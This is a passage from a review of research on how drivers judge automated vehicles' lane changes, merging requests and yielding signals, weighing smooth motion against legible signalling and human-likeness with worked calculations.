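Duration therefore had a larger effect than position on both ratings. The interaction arose because the best position depended on the duration. People rated two-second lane changes worse the later they came. Among four- and six-second lane changes, they preferred those that ended 100 metres before the end of the lane to earlier or later ones. Ehrhardt and colleagues suggest that a late lane change seems forced, because the car has nowhere else to go, and that an early one may be unexpected.

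The length of the merging lane may be another reason. German merging lanes are usually 250 metres long. If the simulated one was too, the earliest lane changes ended only 50 metres into it. Even at 50 km/h, a car covers 56 metres in four seconds and 83 metres in six, so a two-second lane change would have fitted, but the slower ones would have had to start before the merging lane did, which might have looked odd.

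Position also affected the car's forward acceleration. If the car began to speed up at the start of a 250-metre lane, it needed 3.0 m/s² to reach 80 km/h at the earliest position, 1.0 m/s² at the middle one and 0.6 m/s² at the latest. Viewers may have been reacting to these differences as well as to where the car moved over.

### What changed along with duration

Ehrhardt and colleagues report how long each lane change took but not how the car's sideways position changed during it. If the simulator stretched one curve to fit the three durations, all the lane changes were equally smooth, and smoothness cannot explain why the average ratings of the two-second and six-second lane changes differed by 2.2 points for cooperation and 2.8 for criticality. If the curve itself changed, differences in smoothness may have contributed, but the published description is not detailed enough to calculate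 how much.

Several other things changed with duration. Slower lane changes are gentler, as calculated earlier, and also give the driver behind more warning. Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide starts in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane and follows a minimum-jerk curve. Its side reaches the lane marking after 0.7 seconds in the two-second lane change, 1.4 seconds in the four-second one and 2.1 seconds in the six-second one. In the Madrid study described earlier, viewers took an average of 1.2 seconds to respond to a lane change. A driver who took that long would respond to the two-second lane change only when the car was already partly in their lane.

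The gap is harder to work out because it shrinks during the lane change, while the merging car is still slower than the car behind. At the middle position, with an acceleration of 1.0 m/s², it shrinks by 2 metres over two seconds, 8 metres over four and 18 metres over six. Ehrhardt and colleagues kept the distance the same "at the time of" the lane change, which could mean its start or its end. If the distance was the same at the start, the slowest lane changes left the smallest gap, and people still liked them. If it was the same at the end, the slowest lane changes began with 16 metres more room than the fastest.

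The cooperation rating rose by 1.63 points when the lane change lasted four seconds instead of two, but by only 0.60 points (37% as much) when it lasted six seconds instead of four. To help identify what affected the ratings, the table compares these increases with the other rating and with the car's motion, assuming that the shape of the movement stayed the same.

| | Change from 4 to 6 s as a share of the change from 2 to 4 s |
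|---|---|
| Cooperation rating | 37% |
| Criticality rating | 31% |
| Duration | 100% |
| Peak sideways speed | 33% |
| Peak sideways acceleration | 19% |
| Peak sideways jerk | 10% |

The ratings follow peak sideways speed most closely, which makes sense because a driver behind can see sideways speed much more easily than acceleration or jerk. But three durations are too few to confirm this pattern, and a one-point difference may not mean the same thing at every level of a rating scale.

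Clarity of intention probably mattered less than it would in an ordinary lane change. In a draft of their paper, Ehrhardt and colleagues suggested that people read a slow lane change as an announcement, like an early indicator. A reviewer objected that the driver behind already knows a car on a slip road will change lanes, and is unsure only about when it will do so and whether it will go in front. The reviewer thought a slow lane change might just give the driver more time to react, and the published version gives that explanation.

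A better test could compare a smooth four-second lane change with the 7.3-second one described earlier, which includes a pause but has the same peak jerk. The car's side would reach the lane marking at nearly the same time in both, after 1.4 and 1.6 seconds. If people preferred the smooth one, a liking for longer lane changes could not be the reason, because the smooth one is shorter.

### Braking, holding speed and accelerating

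Ehrhardt's simulator experiments varied another car's forward speed instead of its sideways movement. The German experiment had 32 participants and the British one had 27. Each participant joined a motorway beside another car and later drove past a slip road from which another car was joining. In both situations, the other car first drove level with the participant, then accelerated, held its speed or braked.

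Participants already on the motorway gave the best ratings to merging cars that braked. In the UK, the effect sizes for the car's behaviour were 0.58 for criticality and 0.62 for cooperation, close to those for duration in the video study. But a car that braked would usually merge behind the participant, so people may simply have liked being allowed to go first.

The British cars that held their speed are a counterexample to the claim about smoothness. Constant speed involves no jerk, yet participants rated these cars about as badly as the ones that accelerated. All three collisions in this situation involved a car that held its speed. When a car holds its speed and stays level with another as a lane runs out, neither driver knows who will go first.

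In the German experiment, the car that "held its speed" on the slip road did so only until it was three quarters of the way along the merging lane, then braked sharply and merged behind the participant. The car in the braking condition also merged behind, but it slowed earlier and only to about 15% below the participant's speed. Participants found the earlier slowing less critical (partial η² = 0.40) and more cooperative. Both cars gave way, so the merging order cannot easily explain this preference. The earlier slowing was gentler and involved no sudden late correction, which fits the claim about smoothness, but it also let the driver see sooner what the car would do.

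The results were less consistent when participants were joining the motorway themselves. German participants found a car in the motorway lane more cooperative if it braked than if it accelerated or held its speed. In the UK, the car's behaviour had no significant overall effect on either rating. The British slip road had two lanes, and Ehrhardt notes that some participants forced their way onto the motorway before they had fully experienced the other car's behaviour.

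Jokhio, Dürr and colleagues (2024), of Ulm University and Chalmers University of Technology, also questioned drivers who wanted to change lanes, in *Influence of surrounding traffic on lane change dynamics*. Twenty-nine people sat at a steering wheel in front of three large screens and watched their car approach a slower one while another car came up behind in the next lane, 24, 36 or 48 metres back. The car behind braked or accelerated at 2 m/s², or held its speed. When the video stopped, participants decided whether to change lanes and said whether the other driver was being cooperative.

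When the car behind braked, people chose to change lanes more often, decided faster and were more likely to call its driver cooperative. The initial gap had no significant overall effect on their decisions. They rated a car that held its speed as less cooperative than one that accelerated, although this difference was clear only at 24 metres, where the accelerating car passed them and left room behind it. Jokhio and colleagues interpret braking as a clear sign of giving way, but braking also widens the gap, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the signal from that of the extra space.

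Kauffmann and colleagues found that when drivers changed lanes in dense traffic, the harder the car behind braked, the more cooperative they judged it and the less critical they judged the situation. Drivers seem to accept, and even welcome, less gentle braking when it makes room for them.

### Does it matter whether the car looks automated?

The light strip made no significant difference to either rating in the video study (p = 0.25 for cooperation and 0.72 for criticality). This comparison left out two of the 18 videos because the viewer's car had braked much harder in one of them, which showed a car without the strip. For the same reason, the results for duration and position come only from the nine videos with the strip, so the preference for slow lane changes applies directly to cars that viewers took to be automated.

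Yet 72% of the viewers said they expected automated cars to behave differently from human drivers. Of 49 comments explaining why, 19 mentioned more optimised driving, 14 more predictable driving and 11 unexpected behaviour or malfunctions. Ehrhardt and colleagues point out that labelled and unlabelled cars behaved identically in the videos, so viewers saw nothing to confirm either their positive or their negative expectations. People might judge an automated car differently after it makes a mistake.

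The simulator experiments found inconsistent effects. German participants joining the motorway rated labelled cars as less critical (partial η² = 0.21). When they were already on the motorway, the label did not affect their ratings, but they drove more cautiously, leaving a longer time gap between themselves and labelled cars.

British participants left no extra distance and rated labelled cars on the slip road as more cooperative. It is unclear which cars caused this difference. Ehrhardt's follow-up test points to cars that held their speed, with a p-value of 0.039 that appears to be one-sided (a two-sided test would give about 0.08), but in the abstract of the published article, Ehrhardt attributes the difference to cars that braked. Because these effects are small and uneven, how a car moves seems to matter more than whether people think a computer is driving it.

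### From videos to driving

The video study attributes the preference for slow lane changes to the time they give the driver behind to react, but its viewers had no brake pedal and could not react. Their car slowed only after the other car had changed lanes, and because a researcher controlled the braking by hand, it varied slightly between videos. The ratings therefore show how people judged a situation they only watched. Real drivers could have made a slow lane change easier for themselves by slowing down sooner.

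The screen also matters, because a merging car usually looks smaller on a tablet than through a windscreen, so its image moves and grows more slowly than on the road. This may not change the order of the ratings, since it affected every video in the same way, but it may change the size of the differences between them.

Ehrhardt and colleagues cite earlier research in which people perceived traffic situations well from video, and they recommend repeating their study in a simulator. Ehrhardt's simulator experiments did not repeat it, because they did not vary the duration of the lane change. The closest test is the study by Kauffmann and colleagues, which supports the finding on cooperation but not the one on criticality. Ehrhardt attributes this difference to the greater pressure of a slip road, where the merging car has no alternative. The change from a simulator to videos could also explain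 it.

People's general preferences are even less reliable. After the British experiment, participants who had joined the motorway often said they would like cars already on it to hold their speed, although while driving they had rated that behaviour as the least cooperative. Ratings of a specific encounter, even on video, are probably better evidence than a questionnaire about driving in general.

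The fastest lane changes in the videos were also unlike those of automated systems on sale. Mattas (2025) measured assisted lane changes by five production cars on a motorway near Nashville, Tennessee. Four changed lanes more slowly than human drivers do, and the most assertive one took about five seconds. The comparison between the four-second and six-second lane changes is therefore more relevant to these cars than the two-second lane change. Ratings of the four-second and six-second lane changes differed by only 0.60 points for cooperation and 0.66 for criticality.

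## Clear signals against smooth motion when a car asks for a gap

Drivers passing a slip road know that a car on it will have to move over, but in dense city traffic they often cannot tell that the car beside them is trying to enter their lane. If there is no gap large enough for that car, it has to signal its intention and get another driver to make room. The clearest signal may be a movement that the lane change does not require and that makes the car's trajectory less smooth.

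### Formulas for predictable and legible motion

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) is the source of the earlier distinction between predictable motion, which someone who knows the goal would expect, and legible motion, which reveals the goal to someone who doesn't know it. Experiments in the paper confirmed that the two can conflict.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, give a formula for each. They assume that people expect efficient movement, meaning movement with a low cost, C. The cost can be the length of the path, its jerk or anything else the observer expects a robot to keep low:

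predictability = exp(−C)

The score is 1 for a movement that costs nothing and falls towards 0 as the cost rises.

For legibility, the observer considers how much the movement so far has reduced the cost of reaching each possible goal:

probability of a goal ∝ prior probability × exp(V(start) − V(now))

V(start) is the lowest possible cost of reaching that goal from the starting position, and V(now) is the lowest possible cost from the current position. The prior probability is how likely the goal seemed before the movement began. Scaling the results so that they add up to 1 gives the probability of each goal. The legibility score averages the probability of the true goal, P(t), over a movement of duration T:

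legibility = ∫ P(t) × (T − t) dt ÷ ∫ (T − t) dt

The factor T − t gives the most weight to the beginning, when the information is most useful to the observer.

### Staying in lane or changing lanes

Suppose a car in the middle of its lane wants to move 3.5 metres into the next one but has to wait four seconds for a gap. The driver beside the gap thinks the car is equally likely to stay or change lanes. Let the cost be 0.3 times the total squared jerk of the sideways movement, so that the most predictable movement is also the smoothest. The factor of 0.3 is arbitrary and sets how strongly the driver responds to differences in cost. The driver also expects any remaining movement to take four seconds.

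The car can wait in the middle of its lane, or it can move 0.75 metres towards the next lane and stay there. These are the lowest costs of reaching each goal:

| | From the middle of the lane | From 0.75 m to the side |
|---|---|---|
| Changing lanes | 2.58 | 1.60 |
| Staying in lane | 0 | 0.12 |

The offset reduces the cost of changing lanes by 0.98 and raises the cost of staying by 0.12. The probability that the car will change lanes is therefore exp(0.98) ÷ (exp(0.98) + exp(−0.12)), or 75%. If the car waits in the middle of its lane instead, the probability stays at 50%. In an eight-second manoeuvre, the four seconds of waiting account for three quarters of the weight in the legibility score, so the offset raises the score considerably.

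But the offset also makes the trajectory less smooth. Suppose the car moves 0.75 metres in two seconds, holds that position for two seconds and covers the remaining 2.75 metres in four, using minimum-jerk motion for both movements. Its total squared jerk is 18.0 m²/s⁵ and its predictability is 0.005, compared with 8.6 m²/s⁵ and 0.076 for a car that waits and then changes lanes in four seconds. Its log dimensionless jerk is −8.6, the same as for the earlier example of a hesitant car that paused on the lane marking. A deliberate signal can therefore score as badly for smoothness as a hesitant lane change.

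### How much exaggeration helps

Dragan and Srinivasa tested their formulas with videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot and a person, each reaching for one of two nearby objects. The legible movements bent away from the wrong object. Some viewers stopped the video when they thought they knew the goal. The legible movements averaged 6.75 on a score that combined speed with accuracy, compared with 5.73 for the predictable ones. Random guessing would have scored 2.5.

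Other viewers rated how well each movement matched their expectations. The direct movement scored higher for the dot and the person, but not for the robot. Five more people were asked how they expected the robot to reach, and they gave five different answers. Drivers have more shared experience of how cars move, so they may agree more about what is predictable.

In another experiment, with 297 people, Dragan and Srinivasa let the dot take larger and larger detours. Legibility improved up to a certain size of detour and then levelled off. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of the movement. The most exaggerated detour left them less confident and less often right about the dot's goal than a moderate one did, and more inclined to think it was heading for neither goal. A car that moves too far towards the lane marking might similarly make other drivers think it is out of control.

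Exaggerating a motion to make its goal clearer is not always possible. When three goals are side by side, the most legible route to the middle one is direct, since any detour suggests one of the others. Similarly, a car that intends to stay in the middle lane of three can only keep straight. Goyal and colleagues describe a similar case in their hallway experiment, where efficient motion was already the most legible way for a robot to signal which end of the hallway it was heading for.

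### Four ways to request a lane change

*Coming In!* (Lee, Britten and colleagues, 2023) compared four signals in virtual reality. Fourteen licensed drivers sat in a simulated car travelling at 12 metres per second (43 km/h), 20 metres behind another car. A car in the next lane signalled to move into this gap. Participants did not steer or brake, but could press a button to let it in.

The car making the request did one of the following:

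- tilted its body by 2.5 degrees
- used only its indicator
- moved 0.75 metres sideways
- drove up beside the car ahead of the participant, then slowed until it was level with the gap.

In a fifth scenario, it simply drove along in its lane, so that participants would not assume that it always wanted to move over.

| Signal | Requests granted |
|---|---|
| Sideways movement, then indicator | 100% |
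| Indicator alone | 53.8% |
| Body tilt, then indicator | 46.1% |
| Matching the gap, then indicator | 46.1% |
| No request | 0% |

These percentages fit 13 responses rather than 14, because seven out of 13 is 53.8% and six out of 13 is 46.15%. Lee and colleagues do not explain the missing response. The three less successful signals therefore differ by only one person's response.

The indicator came on after each of the movements, so the experiment did not test any movement alone. Tilting and gap matching seem to have added nothing to the indicator's effect, and participants who recognised the tilting car's intention said that the indicator had confirmed it. The sideways movement did make a difference. If the same 13 people responded to both signals, six refused the indicator alone but allowed the sideways request, and nobody did the opposite. A split that one-sided would occur by chance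 about 3% of the time.

Participants also found the sideways movement the clearest request and were most willing to grant it, but they rated it the most aggressive. One person felt angry that the car was trying to enter such a small space, and others felt unsafe because it moved so suddenly. A car 4.6 metres long in the middle of that gap would have less than 8 metres at either end, or about two thirds of a second at that speed. The offset was also large, since a car 1.8 metres wide that moves 0.75 metres from the centre of a 3.5-metre lane is only 10 centimetres from the marking. Drivers in earlier research cited by Lee and colleagues rated an offset of 0.5 metres as more cooperative, but Lee and colleagues chose 0.75 metres because it was easier to see in their simulation.

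Granting a request is therefore a poor measure of comfort and can even reflect a lack of trust, because people may let a car in when they fear it will merge anyway. One participant said she would give way more often to an automated vehicle because it would not recognise that she wanted to refuse.

By contrast, *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) reports that predictable and legible motion increased people's trust and comfort when they worked on a task with a robot. The person and the robot shared a goal in that task, but a car asking for a gap needs another driver to give something up. Making the request clear may get the car into the lane without making the driver any more comfortable.

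### Merging requests on a test track

Potzy, Feuerbach and Bengler (2019), in *Communication strategies for automated merging in dense traffic*, had 40 people judge automatic lane changes by real cars on a test track. They varied when the car switched on its indicator, how hard it braked to reach the gap and whether it moved sideways beforehand. The indicator was crucial, and strong braking also affected how drivers understood the request and whether they cooperated. Sideways movement mattered less.

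Lee and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Braking to line up with a gap resembles their gap matching, which did no better than the indicator. One of their participants noticed the car lining up with the gap but did not take this as a request. On a track, drivers can respond with their own pedals and may notice hard braking more than they would in a headset. The offsets may also have differed in size or speed.

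The harder braking seems to have been the better signal, which fits poorly with the claim that smoothness makes drivers comfortable.

In a second test-track study, *Manual Drivers' Evaluation of Automated Merging Behavior in Dense Traffic* (2019), Potzy, Feinauer and colleagues asked 39 people to evaluate merges into small gaps. The participants preferred efficient lane changes that required them to react as little as possible, and whether the car kept the proper safety distance was not decisive. A clear request might reduce the need to react by letting a driver ease off early, but the car might also reduce it by finding a better gap.

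### Cars meeting at a narrow passage

Drivers also have to negotiate when parked vehicles on both sides of a street leave room for only one car. If two cars arrive from opposite directions at once, the law may not settle who goes first. *Communication between drivers in a road bottleneck scenario* reports that real drivers brake and move to the side of the road to let the other car through. Those who go first usually hold their speed, though some brake and then accelerate.

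*Communication via motion* (2021) tested automated versions of these signals on 34 people in a driving simulator. The oncoming automated car held its speed or braked, with or without a sideways offset. When it used an offset, people got through the passage faster, crashed less and rated its communication more highly.

Rettenmaier and Bengler (2021), in *The Matter of How and When*, followed this with an experiment that compared the offset with a display on the front of the car. Thirty-one people met an automated car that moved 1 metre towards the edge of the road to give way or towards the centre to claim priority. In some trials the display showed an arrow, green for giving way and orange for claiming priority. Nobody crashed in the ordinary trials when the car used the offset, whether or not the display was on. People understood the car best when it used both signals, about equally well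 when it used either one alone, and worst when it used neither.

The sideways movement helped because an oncoming car that only slows down barely changes in appearance, which agrees with the earlier calculations about visual thresholds. But the movement took time to build up, whereas the arrow appeared at once.

Rettenmaier and Bengler checked 248 passages for early braking and found that in 122 of them, drivers had started braking before the car gave any signal. They recommend signalling earlier so that drivers who are free to go do not slow down unnecessarily.

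The car made the offset abruptly, over 10 metres of road, which takes 1.2 seconds at the 30 km/h it kept when claiming priority. If its sideways speed was zero at the start and end, its sideways acceleration must have reached at least 2.8 m/s², more than twice the peak in a smooth four-second lane change. People still understood the offset, but the experiment did not include a slower one for comparison.

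Li (2025), in *Designing Communication for Automated Vehicles in Urban Traffic*, asked forty drivers directly about perceived safety and trust. The drivers met an oncoming car in a simulator at the University of Leeds. Before each trial, they received a message describing the car as either automated or driven by an experimenter at a second simulator behind a curtain. Software controlled the car in every trial, but the experimenter pressed the pedals to make it sound as if someone was driving.

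Participants felt safer, understood the car better and trusted it more when it moved away from them as it gave way. The label made no difference to these ratings. The effect of the movement is the most direct evidence in this group of studies that a movement used as a signal can increase trust. However, moving to the edge of the road also leaves more space, which may partly explain the ratings. Moving towards the centre is an equally deliberate signal but leaves less space, so a fair test of clarity would have to separate the effect of the signal from the effect of the space.

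An offset also means different things to pedestrians and drivers. In *Automated vehicles that communicate implicitly* (2021), an automated car communicated better with pedestrians when it moved towards them to show that it would yield and away from them to show that it would continue. At a narrow passage, drivers read movement away from them as yielding. A planner that used the same rule for both groups would mislead some of them.

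Once a car signals what it will do, it also has to follow through. In a final trial, Rettenmaier and Bengler's car began to give way 50 metres from a passage narrowed only on its own side. At 30 metres it stopped giving way, showed the orange arrow and moved back towards the centre of its lane. All 31 participants said they had noticed the change, but 15 crashed. In two earlier experiments with similar failures, more than 95% had crashed. In *Communication via motion*, such a failure also significantly reduced people's trust in automated vehicles. Reversing a movement makes the trajectory rougher, but these crashes probably had more to do with the car contradicting a signal that drivers had already started to act on.

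### Making the signal itself smooth

A supporter of smoothness can reply that a signal need not be abrupt. In the lane-change example, the car could spread its 0.75-metre offset over all four seconds of waiting instead of moving over in two seconds and then holding that position. The following table compares the three options. In each, the car finishes the lane change in the last four of the eight seconds.

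| | No offset | Offset in 2 s, then hold | Offset over 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways position after 2 s | 0 m | 0.75 m | 0.38 m |
| Peak sideways acceleration while waiting | 0 m/s² | 1.1 m/s² | 0.3 m/s² |
| Total squared jerk | 8.6 m²/s⁵ | 18.0 m²/s⁵ | 5.7 m²/s⁵ |
| Log dimensionless jerk | −5.3 | −8.6 | −7.5 |

Signalling early with a slow offset produces less total squared jerk than using no offset, because the car has less distance to cover once the gap opens. The shape of the movement is still less smooth than that of a single lane change, because the car moves sideways in two parts, but it scores better than the quick offset.

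The disadvantage is that the slow offset has covered only half the distance after two seconds. It may also look like the ordinary drifting that caused false alarms in the Madrid study, and a driver who has learned to ignore drifting may ignore the request too. Switching on the indicator at the start would help the driver interpret the drift.

Engineers can already build this compromise into a planner. Geldenbott and Leung (2024), in *Legible and Proactive Robot Planning for Prosocial Human-Robot Interactions*, make each action more expensive the later it comes, so a robot starts to turn early instead of swerving at the last moment. They also set a budget for how far the robot's movement may fall short of an ideal one:

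inconvenience = (cost of planned movement − cost of ideal movement) ÷ cost of ideal movement

The cost function can include jerk, so the budget can stop the robot from signalling too roughly. In experiments, the method produced safer and more fluent encounters than other planners did. The experiments involved robots avoiding people, and a car would also have to stay in its lane until the gap opened.

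More recent research on legible planning has also dealt mainly with robots. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) cites a finding that a planner can make actions as legible as desired if they are allowed to become inefficient enough, so designers nearly always have to balance legibility against efficiency. According to *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), newer methods based on generative models can produce a continuous range of movements from ambiguous to distinct. Researchers could use such a range to show drivers the same request at several strengths. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) notes that planners are built on different assumptions about what the observer can see. These assumptions matter in traffic because a driver may be looking elsewhere during the first second of a slow offset.

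Some indirect evidence suggests that a signal can be both gentle and clear. Drivers watching a merge preferred slow lane changes, which begin with a gradual sideways movement, though these also gave them more time. Goyal and colleagues found in their hallway experiment that a signal can also make the other person's movement smoother. But of the studies covered here, only the test-track study of braking compared weak and strong versions of the same signal, and the stronger version worked better. Lee and colleagues recommend varying the speed and size of the sideways movement next. For a fair comparison, the slow and fast sideways movements would have to reach the same position at the same moment, and the indicator would have to come on at the same time in both cases.

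## How smooth human drivers are, and whether smooth cars look human

Measurements on real roads show that people drive less smoothly than a good motion planner (software that calculates a car's path and speed in advance), although they walk smoothly. This weakens one argument for smoothness, that smooth motion looks human.

### Drivers compared with motion planners

Zheng, Shyrokau and Keviczky (2023), in *Comfort-oriented driving*, recruited 16 people to drive a route near Woerden in the Netherlands, from a motorway exit through two roundabouts and three bends. Most already knew the road. Zheng and colleagues asked them to drive smoothly and fast, so the results describe people who were trying to be smooth. Of 31 recorded runs they kept 14, mainly those in which the car never fell below 18 km/h and so had probably not given way to anyone. Their measure was:

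acceleration energy = ∫ (forward acceleration² + sideways acceleration²) dt

The planner minimised this quantity plus a penalty for travel time, which Zheng and colleagues adjusted until the planner took as long as each driver. On average, the drivers took 76.5 seconds and used 211.4 m²/s³, 23.5% more energy than the planner. Their root-mean-square acceleration was about 1.7 m/s², only about 11% higher than the planner's, because the energy measure squares acceleration.

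A second planner minimised the slow oscillations that cause motion sickness. By that measure, the drivers did 70.2% worse than the planner on average, and the best driver did 20% worse. Zheng and colleagues suspect that drivers, who rarely feel sick themselves, do not notice what makes their passengers ill.

Both measures use acceleration, so they reflect gentleness more than smoothness. Fluctuations in speed are closer to a measure of smoothness, and in the recordings the drivers' speed fluctuated more than the planner's at frequencies of 0.2 to 1 hertz, or once every one to five seconds. Their steering did not. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this is because hands are more sensitive than feet and the steering wheel gives drivers better feedback than the pedals do.

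A driver 30 metres behind would see little of this unevenness. If a car's speed rises and falls once every two seconds, its acceleration and braking must peak at 4.7 m/s² for its image to grow fast enough to reach the looming threshold. At 10 metres, a peak of about 0.5 m/s² is enough.

The comparison also favours the planner because its runs were only calculated, and assumed a perfect road surface. The real drivers slowed for damaged paving and braked early for the first roundabout, where approaching cars came into view only about 30 metres away. Some of their extra acceleration therefore came from sensible caution.

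Naidja, Font and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Holistic Multi-Criteria Trajectory Evaluation Framework for Autonomous Driving*, measured jerk directly. At a junction without traffic lights in Versailles, their planned left turn had lower jerk, both forwards and sideways, than 11 turns recorded from human driving. This is unsurprising, because their planner penalised any jerk above 0.9 m/s³, a limit that even the smooth six-second lane change calculated earlier would slightly exceed. They selected the 11 turns to represent cautious, balanced and assertive driving, but one driver made them all, under instructions to keep to the middle of the lane. Measurement error also inflates the jerk of the recorded turns, but not that of the planned turn, which was calculated.

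### Overtaking on an Italian motorway

Carello, Ferraris and colleagues (2019) used a much larger sample in *Customer Oriented Vehicle Dynamics Assessment for Autonomous Driving in Highway*. Seven drivers, from students in their twenties to a retired man over 70, made more than 800 overtaking manoeuvres between Turin and Mondovì, each driving in their own style. For the first lane change of each manoeuvre, Carello and colleagues measured the range of sideways acceleration from left to right, the root-mean-square sideways acceleration, the total jerk, and how quickly the path's curvature changed.

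Many of the lane changes took six to nine seconds. The scores clustered around a middle value, which Carello and colleagues treat as a human driving profile, but they varied widely, with no clear link to the driver's age, gender or experience. They had no clear link to duration either, which is odd because a slower lane change of the same shape has a lower peak acceleration. The shapes may have differed a good deal. Noise of up to 0.1 m/s² in the car's sensor may also have hidden an effect of duration, because a smooth nine-second lane change over 3.5 metres peaks at only 0.25 m/s².

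Carello and colleagues then tried to reproduce a typical human lane change. They started with the fifth-degree polynomial that describes minimum-jerk motion, but could adjust only its duration. A more flexible curve, tuned until its scores approached the drivers' averages, fitted better. Like the drivers' average trajectory, it was asymmetric and overshot slightly at the beginning and the end. A car that followed the minimum-jerk curve exactly would therefore be smoother than these drivers, and so slightly unlike them.

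### What makes a passing car look automated

In *What driving style makes pedestrians think a passing vehicle is driving automatically?*, Bazilinskyy, Sakuma and de Winter (2021) asked 24 Nissan employees and interns to stand beside a test track in Japan and watch an electric car go by. A safety driver sat at the wheel in every trial with his hands out of sight. The car took a series of bends in five ways, at about 18 km/h, and stopped at a zebra crossing in four ways, from about 27 km/h. After each pass, participants rated on a five-point scale whether the driving was manual or automated. Each participant saw every movement twice, giving up to 48 judgments per row of the table, which leaves out neutral and missing answers.

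| Movement | Judged automated | Judged manual |
|---|---|---|
| Bends: replay of a recorded human drive | 9 | 32 |
| Bends: keeping towards the middle of the road | 25 | 14 |
| Bends: keeping towards the middle of the lane | 19 | 18 |
| Bends: slowing down and cutting the corners | 21 | 12 |
| Bends: the same at a lower speed | 25 | 15 |
| Stop: braking by the safety driver | 21 | 19 |
| Stop: programmed even braking | 21 | 18 |
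| Stop: late and sudden | 22 | 20 |
| Stop: early braking, then crawling to the line | 21 | 22 |

Participants recognised the replayed human drive, citing its line through the bends, from the outside to the inside and out again, and the distance it kept from people at the roadside. They associated constant speed and a central position with software. The programmed imitations of human driving cut corners and slowed for bends but did not pass as human. Participants noticed that the car steered a little late, ran close to the edge of the road and sometimes braked in the middle of a bend.

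Participants saw how the car stopped but could tell almost nothing from it about who was driving. Some thought an aggressive person had made the sudden stop, while others thought a machine had detected the crossing late. Bazilinskyy and colleagues attribute the disagreement to preconceptions about how people and machines drive.

Smoothness was just as ambiguous. When the car kept towards the middle of its lane, some participants took its smooth, stable movement as a sign that it was automated, while others took it as a sign that a person was driving. This counts against the idea that smooth motion reliably looks human.

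Looking human did not make the car more likeable either. Participants liked the lane-centred car about as much as the replayed human drive, and more than the two imitations. They liked the sudden stop least of the four, although they were almost evenly split over who was driving. Bazilinskyy and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.18 between liking the car and judging it manual, but they first averaged each person's ratings over all the movements. The correlation therefore shows that people inclined to see a human driver were not much more inclined to like the car. It does not show that human-looking movements were no more popular.

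The ratings of the stops again don't isolate the effect of smoothness. The sudden stop reached about 2 m/s², twice the deceleration of the others, but it also began only 15 metres from the stopping point, so a waiting pedestrian learned late that the car would stop. Participants also preferred the safety driver's braking to the crawling stop, which was gentle but had two phases. The slow phase would have lasted nearly ten seconds, and one participant complained that the car "moves forever".

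### From the kerb to the driver's seat

These participants were pedestrians with little to do except watch. They stood still, close to a slow car, and could judge its speed against the background. A following driver has to judge the speed of the car ahead from a slowly growing image while also steering. Pedestrians and following drivers also want different things from a braking car, since a pedestrian waiting to cross wants it to stop, whereas the driver behind may have to stop too.

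The findings about the car's line through bends probably transfer best to following drivers, because they can easily see sideways movement. These drivers may also disagree about what a movement means, since they have their own preconceptions. The preferences among stops would need to be tested again with following drivers before being applied to them.

For *Turing in the Driver's Seat*, Stanton, Eriksson and colleagues filmed a Tesla Model S from the car behind it as it changed lanes on English motorways and dual carriageways. They then showed 60 five-second clips in an online survey and asked whether software or a person had made each lane change. The first generation of Tesla's Autopilot software had made half of them, after the driver operated the indicator, and a person had made the rest. The survey's 769 respondents gave 34,325 judgments, of which 50.3% were correct. They attributed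 50.2% of the software's lane changes and 49.5% of the human ones to software.

With so many judgments, this is strong evidence that people could not tell these particular lane changes apart, but the reason is unclear because Stanton and colleagues did not report how smooth the lane changes were. The two sets may have been equally smooth, or may have differed in ways too small to see in a short, compressed clip. The study also left out changes of speed, where the Woerden drivers differed most from the planner in smoothness.

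*Large Language Model based Interactive Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether drivers could tell if a person or software was controlling another car. In two linked simulators, one person drove straight across a junction while another car turned left across their path. Behind a curtain, either another person or software built around a large language model controlled the turning car. The software chose among trajectories that it had scored for travel time and jerk. Across 44 tests with 22 volunteers, 57% of the drivers' guesses were correct. The drivers rated the software's naturalness at 3.9 out of 5 and the human's at 4.1.

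Penalising jerk therefore did not make the software easy to recognise. But with 44 guesses, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 72%, so a larger sample might show that drivers can often recognise it. Participants in the merging experiment by Scarì and colleagues often noticed differences without being told to look for them, though the colours of the cars helped.

In other versions of this test, the judges ride in the car, so their guesses are a poor guide to what a driver outside would perceive.

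Stanton and colleagues want cars to display their driving mode on all sides because other drivers may be unable to tell when software is in control. They admit that some drivers might then bully the cars.

### How researchers score similarity to human driving

Guesses are slow to collect, so engineers often compare a planned trajectory with a recorded human one. Three common measures are:

average displacement error = average distance between the two cars' positions at the same moments

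final displacement error = distance between their positions at the last moment

dynamic time warping distance = smallest total distance between matched positions, when the matching may stretch or compress time but must keep the order

The first two are in metres. Dynamic time warping is useful when two cars make the same movement at slightly different times.

Suppose a driver takes six seconds to move 3.5 metres sideways into another lane, and also sways 5 centimetres to either side every two seconds. The table compares three automated cars with this driver over seven seconds, using only sideways position.

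| | Average displacement error | Mean squared jerk |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy, including the sway | 0 m | 1.3 m²/s⁶ |
| Minimum-jerk motion, same start | 0.03 m | 0.16 m²/s⁶ |
| Minimum-jerk motion, starting 1 s later | 0.5 m | 0.16 m²/s⁶ |

The exact copy is the most similar to the human driver and the least smooth. Removing the sway cuts mean squared jerk to about an eighth but adds 3 centimetres of error. Starting a second later adds far more error without affecting smoothness. The final displacement error is zero for all three cars because each ends in the middle of the new lane. Dynamic time warping would rate the two smooth cars as equally similar to the driver, since it can match the late car's movement to the earlier one.

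Displacement errors therefore mostly measure where and when a car moves, and they depend on which driver it is compared with. Another person driving in the same place might have started two seconds later, and would then score as less human than either smooth car. A fairer test would measure whether the automated car differs from human drivers more than they differ from one another. Carello and colleagues avoid relying on a single driver by matching average scores, but two quite different trajectories can have the same total jerk.

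### Minimum jerk or ordinary human motion

Engineers who aim for minimum jerk can argue that human driving is uneven because people work the pedals with their feet, and that the unevenness has no value. The planner at Woerden drove more gently than the human drivers and took no longer. Bazilinskyy and colleagues conclude that people can like automated vehicles that don't drive as humans do, and suggest that a mechanical style, such as keeping to the middle of the lane, may be the better aim.

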